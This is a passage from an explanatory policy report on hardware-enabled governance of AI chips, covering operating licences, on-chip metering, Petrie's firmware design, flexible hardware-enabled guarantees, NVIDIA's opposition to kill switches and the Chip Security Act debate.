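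### The CNAS and RAND proposals

In January 2024, CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The two reports turned these arguments into a programme of work. BIS had asked the public for technical ideas to support its export controls. The RAND report's subtitle refers to exempting chips that those controls would otherwise cover.

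CNAS bases its case on security features already in use. An iPhone blocks unauthorised apps, Google remotely checks that chips in its data centres are running the right software, and many online games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. CNAS proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip.

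The module would also let owners prove facts about how they used a chip, such as how much computation went into training a model, without handing over the model or the data. CNAS treats these proofs as the normal way to apply rules, and reserves operating licences for enforcement against owners who refuse to take part or turn out to have obtained the chip illegally. It wants the mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, but doesn't rule out limited versions on consumer graphics cards if those cards come under export control.

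CNAS acknowledges that chipmakers did not design existing security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It therefore proposes starting with firmware updates for chips going to countries where diversion is likely. Later chips would show signs of tampering visible to inspectors, and later still they would resist tampering altogether. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate hardware security. Ansari notes that the estimate allows a further four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

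Kulp and colleagues concentrated on the parts of a licensing scheme. In a report Kulp also co-wrote, O'Gara and colleagues describe three of them: the licence, the meter and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when it has no valid licence. The throttle could restrict only some of the chip's functions, such as moving data to and from memory.

The choice of what to count affects whom the scheme would burden. O'Gara and colleagues list several possibilities, adapted from the RAND paper:

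| What the meter counts | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| Calculations with decimals | High-accuracy matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in AI |
| Calculations with whole numbers | Faster matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Handling the model's internal values and batches of training data |
| Data exchanged with other GPUs | Training or running one model across several chips |
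| Energy or clock cycles | How much the chip is in use, whatever the work |

A meter for traffic between GPUs could restrict a company training a large model while barely affecting someone using a single chip, whereas a meter for clock cycles would affect both equally. Counting several quantities would make tampering harder to hide, because if an owner slowed one counter, its readings would be inconsistent with the others.

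NVIDIA's H100 already counts calculations, data transfers and power use, and the RAND paper suggests adapting those counters. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a determined owner, since firmware can access the counters and NVIDIA built them to find faults. They might be good enough for a cloud company that wants to comply with domestic rules, but a smuggler would have every reason to interfere with them.

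### Petrie's firmware design

James Petrie's 2024 paper gives the most detailed account of how an operating licence might work on chips that already exist. He aimed for the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver quickly, if possible as a firmware update. He wanted it to inconvenience approved owners as little as possible while making the chips very hard for anyone else to use.

Petrie's scheme counts clock cycles because they correspond closely to time in use, which is easy to write into a regulation, and because every AI chip can count them. He thinks the firmware would probably be simpler than NVIDIA's limiter for Ethereum mining because the scheme doesn't depend on what the chip is calculating.

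Each licence is a small file with an allowance of clock cycles, the number of the chip it is for and a number of its own. The regulator signs it with a private key. (Petrie leaves open which body that should be but thinks it should probably not be the chip maker, which might approve applications to avoid bad publicity.) The chip then works as follows:

1. The chip completes secure boot. Its firmware contains both the licence check and the regulator's public key, so an owner can't substitute a different key without invalidating the manufacturer's signature.
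2. The firmware looks for a licence in the chip's storage. The owner can load several in advance to avoid interruptions.
3. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the regulator's signature is valid and that the allowance is a sensible figure, not a negative number for example. The licence's own number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
4. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, asks for a new one and does no calculations.
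5. If one passes, the chip records the licence's number in secure memory and then adds the allowance to its meter. The order matters. If the chip added the allowance first, an owner might cut the power before it made the record and then use the same licence again.
6. The meter falls as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

When a chip's licence runs out, the chip can carry on if another licence is waiting. Otherwise its work stops, which on a large training run could hold up thousands of other chips. An owner would therefore want a reserve of licences, which the regulator would want to keep small. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, the regulator could ask for an attestation that the chip had used its earlier ones.

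The chip keeps its usage meter in ordinary memory, so any unused part of a licence is lost when the power goes off. Saving it would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't, and Petrie doesn't assume that current chips have any to spare. Fuses are more secure, and chips already use them for rollback protection. The same kind of counter could record used licences, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of unused fuses may remain.

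For a chip with no secure memory to spare, Petrie offers another method. The chip generates a random number each time it starts, and the owner sends it to the regulator, which signs a reply that works only with that number. An old reply won't work at the next start, so the chip doesn't need to remember which licences it has used. But the regulator has to answer every time a chip restarts, at any hour, or the chip stays off.

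### How long a licence would last

At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, Petrie's sample licence of 10^15 clock cycles lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days.

The licence has no expiry date, so it lasts longer on a slower chip. At 1.2 GHz it would last 9.6 days. A licence doesn't run down until the owner loads it, which is why stockpiling matters.

The number of spare fuses limits how short licences can be. Because a fuse can't be reset, the chip has to use up at least one to record each licence, whatever numbering system the designers choose. A chip with 100 spare fuses can therefore accept at most 100 licences in its lifetime. If it used licences of 10^15 cycles, it would run out after about 22 months. To last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days:

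1,826 days ÷ 100 ≈ 18.3 days, or about 2.7 × 10^15 cycles.

| Spare fuses | Shortest licence for a five-year life | Clock cycles in each licence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days | 8.9 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10^15 |
| 300 | 6 days | 0.9 × 10^15 |

These figures assume that the chip never loses power. If it does, the remaining allowance is lost and the next licence uses another fuse. A chip with 100 spare fuses that was powered off once a week would reach its last licence in less than two years, however many cycles each licence allowed. After that, the chip would be useless unless the firmware could switch to asking the regulator at every start. Data-centre operators restart servers for repairs and updates, so a scheme that relied only on fuses would need many more of them or a safe way to save the meter reading when the power goes off.

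The regulator's workload looks manageable. An owner of 10,000 chips with 18-day licences would need about 200,000 licences a year. A computer can sign that many very quickly, and the owner could download them all at once. The regulator would need more time to decide whether to grant the licences than to issue them.

Longer licences give the regulator less control, though. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and plans a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so the run would take about 12 days at that speed, and a company with 18-day licences could finish it without renewing them. Real training falls well short of peak speed. At a third of peak, the run would take about five weeks, and the regulator would have five chances to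 refuse a renewal with 6.8-day licences but only one with 18-day licences.

### From a design to a working chip

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Deployment to new and already sold chips might take a year in the best case. A more secure version built into the hardware would follow in two to four years. He called these estimates rough because he had no access to the internal design of any commercial AI chip. His evidence that existing hardware would suffice came mainly from NVIDIA's product brief for the H100, which lists secure boot and rollback protection but doesn't give the number of spare fuses.

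No chipmaker is publicly known to have built such a licence. More than two years after the CNAS and RAND reports, Ansari rated on-chip metering as still needing research and development, a grade for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The rating rests on public documents, so a company could have a private version. But if Petrie's estimate of three months for a prototype was about right, that is very little work for NVIDIA, and the reason for the delay is unlikely to be technical. No government has required such a licence, and a maker that built one would be helping to create something that could disable its customers' machines.

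Other researchers have not ruled out using firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says firmware updates may make operating licences possible on current chips. It suggests that a regulator could also use the licences to collect information, by making each renewal depend on the chip reporting its activity or location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same mechanism as a way for governments or an international body to halt AI development on chips already in service, but predicts that manufacturers will include it only if a regulation or treaty requires them to. Bills before the US Congress have so far focused on verifying where chips are.

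Few owners of chips already sold would volunteer to install a firmware update that could later disable them. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install it, make it a condition of easier approval for future purchases, or let manufacturers tie it to the warranty. A smuggler who wants nothing further from the manufacturer or the government would ignore all three. The firmware design therefore works best on new chips, because the factory can install the licence check and set the chips to reject older firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes further, proposing thousands of small licence checks spread through the chip's circuits.

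### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Under Petrie's 2024 design, the issuer can refuse a renewal for any reason. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate system in which the chip itself could check whether its owner was following a rule. Onni Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report, which had already made the case for licences.

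Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, so it could keep a reliable record of the AI chip's work. The designers would publish the whole design so that rival governments could inspect it. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

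The system could be used in two ways. In the first, the guarantee processor only verifies. For example, a company might want to show that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. The processors in its data centre would each record their share and combine the records into one signed statement that the total was below the limit. An outsider could check the signature without learning the exact total or seeing the model. A company could also prove that it had not secretly trained a model by showing that the recorded work added up to its chips' full capacity.

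In the second case, the guarantee processor enforces a rule. It might block any training run above a set size, or pause one until the model passed a safety test. The owner alone could set the rules, or a group of governments could set them jointly. The processor would need regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the chip if the owner didn't install one.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues keep operating licences as an option within this system. A regulator could require a licence only for very large training runs and grant it after an audit, or require one for any use of the chip, which they acknowledge would amount to a remote off-switch. They add that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of off-switch. An owner controls the chip's connections and could block a shutdown message, but can't forge a renewal signed by the regulator.

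Proponents regard rules checked on the chip as less intrusive, partly because the check happens next to the data and only the result has to leave. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), claimed that local checks would also remove the need for central registers of chips, location tracking or human inspections. But under the international agreement described in the 2025 report, governments would still monitor chip factories, keep a database of powerful chips and inspect some data centres, because someone could otherwise train a model on chips without the guarantee processor.

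The other reason is that a general rule applies to everyone. A regulator that issues licences can cut off one company and spare its competitor, while a limit on the size of training runs would apply to both. The three-month update complicates this argument, because whoever signs the updates could stop every chip by not signing the next one, much as a regulator could stop one chip by not renewing its licence. But if everyone receives the same update, it would be hard to withhold it quietly or from only one owner.

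To limit the damage an issuer could do, Petrie and colleagues suggest a minimum set of permitted uses, which they compare to a bill of rights. If a licence or ruleset expired, the chip would fall back to these uses instead of shutting down. A small group of chips with only a slow connection to the outside might always be allowed to run, on the grounds that nobody could train a dangerous model with it. Chips might also always be allowed to run a popular model that the authorities had already signed as safe. A business that only runs existing models might then never need an operating licence. However, the minimum would have to be hard to change to protect anyone, so any mistake in it would also be hard to correct.

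Unlike a clock-cycle licence, the flexible design also has to recognise workloads. A developer could get round a limit on large training runs by training several smaller models, each specialised in certain questions, and combining them later, so that each chip runs only a permitted model. Petrie and colleagues think the combined system would be weaker than one large model, so regulators could compensate by setting lower limits. They also accept that a chip cannot detect what its owner does with a result. For example, a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

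They concede that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse", and propose requiring several major states to approve every rule. They consider verification without enforcement much safer because it would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. A government could still pass a law requiring companies to produce the proofs, but it would have to use courts and inspectors against those that refused, as it does now.

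The system would take longer to build than Petrie's firmware. The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 if there was a concerted research effort. In April 2026, Ansari listed the design among the metering proposals that still needed research and development. The design might also slow the AI chip down, since all of the chip's traffic has to pass through the guarantee processor. Ansari found no published work on this possible slowdown. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early versions could adapt the network cards that already connect AI servers, with locks, seals and cameras in place of a tamper-proof enclosure.

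## The case for keeping sales licences and state control apart

Someone can accept that a seller charges for locked features and still think that no government should be able to switch off a chip. NVIDIA, for example, charges for vGPU licences but opposes any mechanism that would let an outsider disable its processors. It explained why in August 2025, a few days after China questioned it about one of its chips.

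### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, the chip NVIDIA had slowed down to comply with American export rules. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal security. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the US government had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier.

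The regulator gave two grounds for summoning NVIDIA, according to the English text in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The first was true, since members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. The second went beyond the public evidence, since no chipmaker is known to have built a remote shutdown into an AI chip.

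NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cites anonymous sources who said that by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, particularly for government work. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so we can't tell how much the fear that chips could be stopped remotely contributed to the notices. But a foreign regulator had cited a bill that Congress had not passed as a reason to distrust a chip already on sale.

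### What NVIDIA objects to

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded in a post on the company's website, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he wrote that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches (ways to disable them remotely).

Reber distinguished features that an owner chooses from controls that someone else imposes. NVIDIA offers software for diagnostics, performance monitoring and updates, which runs with the customer's knowledge and consent. Reber said that the "find my phone" and remote-wipe functions on smartphones, which some people cite as models for a GPU kill switch, are optional and under the user's control. He compared buying a GPU with a hardwired kill switch to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking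 brake.

Whether a control is in software or hardware does not determine who holds it. Petrie's operating licence could arrive as a firmware update and still be beyond the owner's control. Intel On Demand ran its checks inside the processor, but it added only features that the customer had ordered.

Some of NVIDIA's products also don't fit the distinction well. Owners of its gaming cards with an Ethereum mining limiter couldn't turn the limiter off, and a vGPU customer's virtual machine stops running CUDA after 24 hours without a licence. NVIDIA could answer that it told buyers about both restrictions before they paid, but a government could announce an operating licence just as openly. Reber's objection to secret backdoors wouldn't apply to a licence that every buyer knew about, so opponents would need other arguments against it.

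### A target for attackers

Reber called built-in kill switches a gift to hackers, because an attacker who gained control of a switch could stop every chip that had it. He listed equipment that contains NVIDIA GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. Secure systems normally have several layers of protection, so that no single failure shuts everything down.

An attacker could disable chips that need operating licences without sending them anything. If every chip used Petrie's sample licence, which lasts about a week, and ransomware disabled the regulator's signing system, chips whose owners had no spare licences would stop working over the following week, whether they belonged to a hospital or a smuggler. NVIDIA's GPUs already need the company's signature for new firmware, but they would keep running their existing firmware if NVIDIA could no longer sign.

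Advocates offer three partial answers. Petrie would let owners load several licences in advance, but a reserve large enough to keep a hospital running through a three-month outage would also let a thief use the chips for three months. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip without a valid licence could fall back to a minimum set of permitted uses. The best answer comes from CNAS, which wants the mechanism mainly on high-performance data-centre chips. This would leave out most of the equipment on Reber's list.

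The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the objection to location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the checks would use attestation features already in the chips and so add no new hardware vulnerabilities. This reply doesn't address software. A program that answers outside messages could have flaws, although a flaw in it wouldn't necessarily let anyone stop the chip.

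Reber also pointed to the Clipper chip, in which researchers found serious flaws. The Fund considers the comparison misguided because Clipper let officials read private messages and used secret algorithms, while a location check would reveal only a chip's approximate location. An operating licence would have more in common with Clipper, because every user would have to trust whoever held the keys.

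### Buyers abroad

American chipmakers also fear losing foreign customers. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. He warned that rushing such complex and costly features into law could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. NVIDIA belongs to the association, but according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a congressman says the company's representatives told him privately that the bill's measures were feasible.

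Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, predicted in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would advertise their products as tracking-free. America's allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that they might consider more private. Flynn thinks the allies' existing worries about American technology are unfounded, but expects a mandate to make those worries worse. TechNet, also a trade group, adds that many countries have strict laws on where data may be stored and who can access it, and that the bill could create uncertainty about who controls computers on their territory.

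The bill's supporters think location checks would increase exports. Without them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues, the United States must either block sales to regions where smuggling is likely or accept the smuggling. Blocked buyers also have a reason to turn to China, though the Fund notes that China can't yet make enough chips to meet world demand. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* also argues that confidence in where chips end up would let American companies sell them more widely.

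Little evidence supports either prediction. Flynn's examples of countries turning away from American products concern software, and the Fund doesn't name a country that gained access to chips by accepting tracking. The H20 inquiry is a poor guide too, because the United States was already restricting sales to China, whereas it wants to sell freely to its allies.

The objection is stronger against operating licences than against the bill. A location report does little harm to a data centre owner who has told the truth about where the chips are, but a data centre stops if its operating licences aren't renewed. A foreign government buying chips for its hospitals or its army would have to trust the present American administration and every later one for as long as it used them.

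### Who decides which chips stop

A government could use a power meant for smuggled chips against other targets. It might delay licence renewals for an ally during a trade dispute, or for a company that had criticised it. Officials can already stop a company from buying more chips, but the ones it owns keep working, as the H800s in China did after the rules changed. If chips needed an operating licence, officials could also disable the ones a company already owns by refusing to renew it.

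Advocates accept the risk and propose ways to limit it. CNAS would require licences only of owners who refused to cooperate or had obtained their chips illegally, and Petrie and colleagues want several major states to approve every rule. Both safeguards would work only if the issuer continued to obey them. A company wrongly refused a renewal might win in court, but its chips could be idle in the meantime.

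Supporters of the Chip Security Act avoid the problem by not asking for a remote stop. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the bill says it must not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make the chip stop working outside an approved area). The Fund says this forbids kill switches, but the quoted words only mean that the bill doesn't require them, so a chipmaker could still be free to install one.

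Opponents also doubt that the requirements would stay limited to location. Flynn pointed out that a later version of the bill raised the possibility of requiring "workload verification methods", which he feared would make companies report to the government what customers were running. Such reports would reveal much more than a chip's location, though they wouldn't let anyone stop the chip from running.

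### What controls on chips can miss

Controls on chips may also miss other sources of progress in AI. Flynn wanted Congress to act against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. He said Chinese companies were doing this on a large scale to American models. A location check on a GPU wouldn't detect it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Chinese companies renting computing power in approved countries. A location check wouldn't reveal this either, because the chips' reported location, such as Malaysia, would be correct.

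Better training methods would cause trouble for any fixed limit on computation. Suppose that a regulator required licences only for training runs above 10^26 operations, and that new methods halved the computation needed for a given result each year. Three years later, a model that had needed 10^26 operations would need

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25,

an eighth of the limit. The regulator could lower the limit to match, but each reduction would bring more ordinary companies into the scheme.

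Advocates can reply that distillation still takes computing power, and that the leading developers can combine better methods with more chips. An operating licence could also cover rented chips, since the regulator could refuse renewals to a data centre with forbidden customers, but it would first have to identify those customers. Controls on chips can probably delay a rival, but they won't keep it from gaining a particular capability for long.

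Flynn proposed giving BIS more money and staff instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that about 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024, and doesn't think enforcement can wait for years of further study. More inspectors and location checks could work together, since the checks would show inspectors where to look.

### Intel's processor serial number

Flynn acknowledged that companies have valid commercial reasons to check where their chips are, but he feared that a government mandate would make customers suspicious of the technology. In 1999, customers quickly turned against an Intel feature that identified their computers.

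That January, Intel announced that every Pentium III would contain a unique serial number that software could read. *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (High, 2000), a briefing Intel had sent to PC makers the previous March, explained that companies could use the number to keep track of their computers, and online shops could use it alongside a password to check who a customer was.

Privacy groups saw the number as a way to track people across the internet. On 25 January, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the company Junkbusters launched a boycott with a parody of Intel's logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Four hours later, according to the Associated Press' *Intel to change Pentium III due to privacy concerns* (1999), Intel promised to turn the number off by default on future chips and to give customers free software to keep it off. On chips already in production,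 the number came back on whenever the computer restarted.

This didn't satisfy the protesters. David Banisar of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that websites could still refuse entry to anyone who didn't disclose the number. Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union, in the group's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, compared the number to the Social Security numbers that Americans use as general identification. High answered that the processor did not broadcast the number, and that a website could read it only by sending software to a computer whose owner had turned the feature on.

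In spring 2000, Intel decided to leave the serial number out of its next processor, code-named Willamette. Pentium III chips kept it, according to Nextgov's *Intel* (2000). An unnamed Intel source told McCullagh (2000), in *Intel Nixes Chip-Tracking ID*, that the benefits didn't outweigh the "bad rep". Intel officially denied that pressure from privacy groups was the cause. In The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), an Intel spokesman said that security companies hadn't adopted the number, and Microsoft said it had never used it and knew of no software company that had. The protests probably mattered more because so few customers would miss the feature.

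The Pentium III's serial number could not stop the processor from working, and protesters worried mainly about websites, not governments. The case shows that a feature that only reports information can lead customers to protest, even when no law requires the feature. It is weaker evidence about companies that buy servers. Intel's later Xeon processors also had identity numbers, which Intel On Demand used, but critics of On Demand mostly complained about its fee.

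Suspicion has since spread to commercial licences. In August 2025, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) suggested that American AI chips might already contain features for licence locking and usage monitoring. It cited these features and the Chip Security Act in asking whether the United States was overextending its power. Intel's locks and meters existed to charge customers, but a foreign buyer can't easily verify that such features have no other purpose. The worry has some basis, because a government could order a seller to stop renewing a customer's licences. This would affect a vGPU customer but not the owner of a one-time On Demand licence.

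The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that customers already accept more intrusive monitoring. Data-centre operators use tools promoted by NVIDIA to record each GPU's power use and temperature, which could reveal when a company is training a model. But a customer may willingly share data with a supplier and still object to a government receiving it. O'Gara and colleagues hope that chip makers will support on-chip controls because the controls could also enforce sales terms. That second use gives a buyer who already distrusts the seller's motives a reason to avoid the chip.

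### Reporting without stopping

A middle position between operating licences and no controls is that chips may report facts such as their identity or location, but nobody outside should be able to stop them from running. The Fund defends the Chip Security Act on this basis. Companies would collect the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

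A July 2025 draft of the bill, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed several methods. A company could inspect the site, certify that chips under its own secure control were all accounted for, or time a signal between the chip and a trusted server. Sites with no internet connection could use the first two. The Fund says that timing can place a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 km. The signal has to travel 160 km there and back, which takes at least

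160 km ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 0.53 milliseconds.

A reply within that time proves that the chip is within 80 km of the server. A later reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may simply be slow, so servers must be near the places where chips are supposed to be.

NVIDIA described its monitoring service as optional and said its GPUs had no tracking hardware or kill switches. In November 2026, however, it made the service compulsory for some foreign companies that rent out AI chips, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Those customers still control the software, but they can no longer decline it. Banisar had earlier made a similar complaint about Intel's serial number, which people could turn off unless a website required it.

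Keeping the two apart means giving up the ability to disable a chip after it has been diverted. TechSpot notes that NVIDIA could detect a GPU in a forbidden region but has no technical means to deactivate it. In the reported Malaysian case, the 2,400 chips would have stopped responding from the data centre soon after the buyer removed them. Officials could then have refused the buyer's next order and traced the people involved, instead of relying on an inspection that the chips had already passed, but the chips would have kept working in China for years.

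A smuggler could also turn off the reporting. A missing report would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove smuggling, because a power cut or network fault would look the same to the regulator. With an operating licence, the regulator wouldn't need to know why a chip had stopped reporting, because the chip would stop working when its allowance ran out.

The industry groups would not be satisfied either, since they oppose mandatory location checks even without a remote stop. Petrie and colleagues consider verification alone much safer than enforcement, but it would do less to uphold an international agreement. If governments agreed to pause the training of large models, reports from chips could help show who was breaking the agreement. A government could inspect a data centre or cut off its electricity on its own territory, but not in a country that refused to cooperate.

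## What a sales licence does and what a regulator would need

Advocates of operating licences want a lock that works even where inspectors can't go, and some argue that industry already sells something close to one. In January 2024, CNAS wrote that companies already used hardware operating licences "in some commercial contexts", but the summary of its report names no product. O'Gara and colleagues name Intel On Demand. According to Ansari, RAND also names it when describing a scheme in which an AI chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expired.

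Ansari also calls On Demand "commercially viable", although Intel had archived the programme's code five months earlier. Even if On Demand had sold well, it would have been only a partial precedent, because Intel designed it for a different purpose.

### Intel On Demand and an operating licence

NVIDIA's vGPU licences belong in the comparison too, because in some respects they come closer than Intel's to what a regulator would need.

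| | Intel On Demand | NVIDIA vGPU licence | Operating licence for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | One feature | One virtual machine's use of a GPU | The whole chip |
| Without a licence | Everything else works | Full speed for 20 minutes; AI computing stops after 24 hours | The chip does nothing, or runs very slowly |
| How long it lasts | Usually the life of the chip | One day by default | Until the allowance runs out, for example after about a week |
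| Why anyone counts | To bill the customer | To keep loans within the number of licences bought | To stop the chip |
| Who has the chip | A paying customer | A paying customer | Possibly a smuggler or a hostile government |
| Who grants it | Intel | NVIDIA, through a licence server | A regulator or several governments |

A vGPU customer who stops renewing its licence eventually can't train an AI model, but the software that enforces this runs on the customer's own virtual machine. On Demand's check runs inside the processor, where the customer can't easily reach it, but a missing licence only leaves a feature off. No company is publicly known to sell a processor that checks an expiring licence internally and stops working altogether without one.

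Intel's meter and a regulator's could count in much the same way. Intel designed its meter to produce a certificate, which the customer's software reads and the provider turns into a bill. If nobody collected the readings, the provider would lose money, but the accelerator would presumably keep working. With an operating licence, the chip itself has to compare the count with its allowance and halt when the allowance runs out. Petrie adds that the chip must make this check often, during operations that are hard to avoid, or an owner could write software that bypasses it.

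A company that buys On Demand also has little reason to attack it, because doing so would save the price of an accelerator but risk the company's relationship with its supplier. Someone with 2,400 smuggled chips has no such relationship to lose, and breaking the operating licences would gain them the use of every chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip security has mostly aimed to protect a device's user from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker. CNAS cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a well-designed control because it deters theft and blocks unauthorised software. The Secure Enclave is a weak precedent for operating licences, since most iPhone owners want it to work.

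### Parts that already exist

An operating licence could reuse Intel's signed file almost unchanged, with an allowance of clock cycles in place of the list of features. Modern AI chips already have the identity numbers that such files need. For a chip without an identity number, Petrie suggests generating a random number and keeping it in secure memory.

A regulator could also reuse the counters, but would use them much more heavily. A Xeon might take a few On Demand licences in its lifetime, while a chip that needed a new licence every day for five years would take about 1,825. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie allows 2,000 write-once bits to record licences in one version of his design.

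Secure boot is the closest feature in current products to an off-switch for the whole chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of throttling, because a chip with unapproved firmware doesn't start at all. But the maker's approval doesn't expire, so a chip that starts with approved firmware today can normally start with it next year. Petrie and colleagues propose a compulsory update every three months, which would add an expiry date.

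The parts that would enforce a licence are missing: a meter that the owner can't slow down, a circuit that halts the chip when its allowance runs out, and a public authority's key on the chip. Petrie has described such circuits in detail, but Ansari reports that nobody has manufactured his design or tested it against physical attacks. On Demand is therefore good evidence that a processor can check a licence made for it alone, but not that a chip can enforce a licence against the person holding it.

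### A chip that stops by default

If a customer loses an On Demand key, the accelerator stays off until they replace it, but the server's ordinary cores can do the same work more slowly. A chip whose operating licence doesn't arrive does no work or, under the scheme RAND described, would run at 1 per cent of its speed, so a ten-minute job would take nearly 17 hours. An engineer might use a chip that slow to look for a fault, but a hospital couldn't rely on it to process scans.

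Petrie calls this arrangement a deadman's switch, like the control that stops a train when the driver lets go. An honest owner who loses contact with the issuer is therefore in the same position as a thief.

An outage hurts that owner less if the chip can keep licences in reserve. If a storm cuts off a data centre's power and internet connection, chips with Petrie's firmware design lose what remains of their current licences, but each can load another from storage when the power returns.

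The thousands of small checks in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches*, called security blocks, can't keep such a reserve. Each block's allowance starts at zero when the power comes on. The block then generates a new random number and needs a reply signed for that number, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The chips stay off until the data centre can reach the issuer. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would help chips that have lost only their internet connection. If the power has also failed, the owner would need to use a satellite link or carry storage devices by hand, which Petrie also suggests.

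Some data centres deliberately have no outside connection. With the firmware design, their owners could carry in a batch of licences at a time, but with security blocks they would have to carry data both ways at every renewal. Petrie's calculations assume 1,000 blocks per chip, each with a 16-byte random number. For a site with 10,000 chips, the outgoing data would come to

10,000 × 1,000 × 16 bytes = 160 MB.

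At 64 bytes each, a common size for this kind of signature, the replies would total 640 MB. The requests and replies would both fit on a cheap memory stick, but Petrie assumes two licences per block per day, so someone would have to make the trip twice daily, and again after every power cut, unless the issuer granted longer licences. A site that handles military secrets might forbid these trips. The issuer could also tell from the requests how many chips were running there.

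Reserves help honest owners, but they delay the moment when a refusal takes effect. A chip with *R* spare licences, each lasting *L* days, can run for up to (*R* + 1) × *L* days after the regulator stops issuing them. With four spares of 6.8 days each, that is

5 × 6.8 = 34 days.

An owner who expects a refusal can make its spare licences last longer by using the chips less, because Petrie's licences are measured in clock cycles, not days. The regulator could allow a hospital more spares than a little-known company in a country with frequent smuggling, but it would then have to judge how far to trust each owner.

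An issuer can also close down. The apparent end of On Demand shouldn't affect features that customers had already activated. But if a private company that issued operating licences went bankrupt, its customers' chips would stop as their reserves ran out. The company's administrators could keep the signing system running or sell it, perhaps to an owner the customers wouldn't have chosen.

A government agency is less likely than a company to go bankrupt, but it can lose its budget or its legal authority. The US executive order that required developers to report large training runs lasted only 15 months, from October 2023 to January 2025. An AI chip may stay in use for several times as long.

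Ending a licensing scheme safely would take planning. In the firmware design, the issuer couldn't end the scheme by signing one enormous final licence, because the chip would lose it at the next power cut. The chip maker would have to release firmware without the check. In the security blocks, the issuer's public key is a permanent part of the circuit, so no update could remove the check. Someone would have to keep signing licences or publish the secret key. Publishing the key would also unlock every smuggled chip that relied on it.

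### Who would sign

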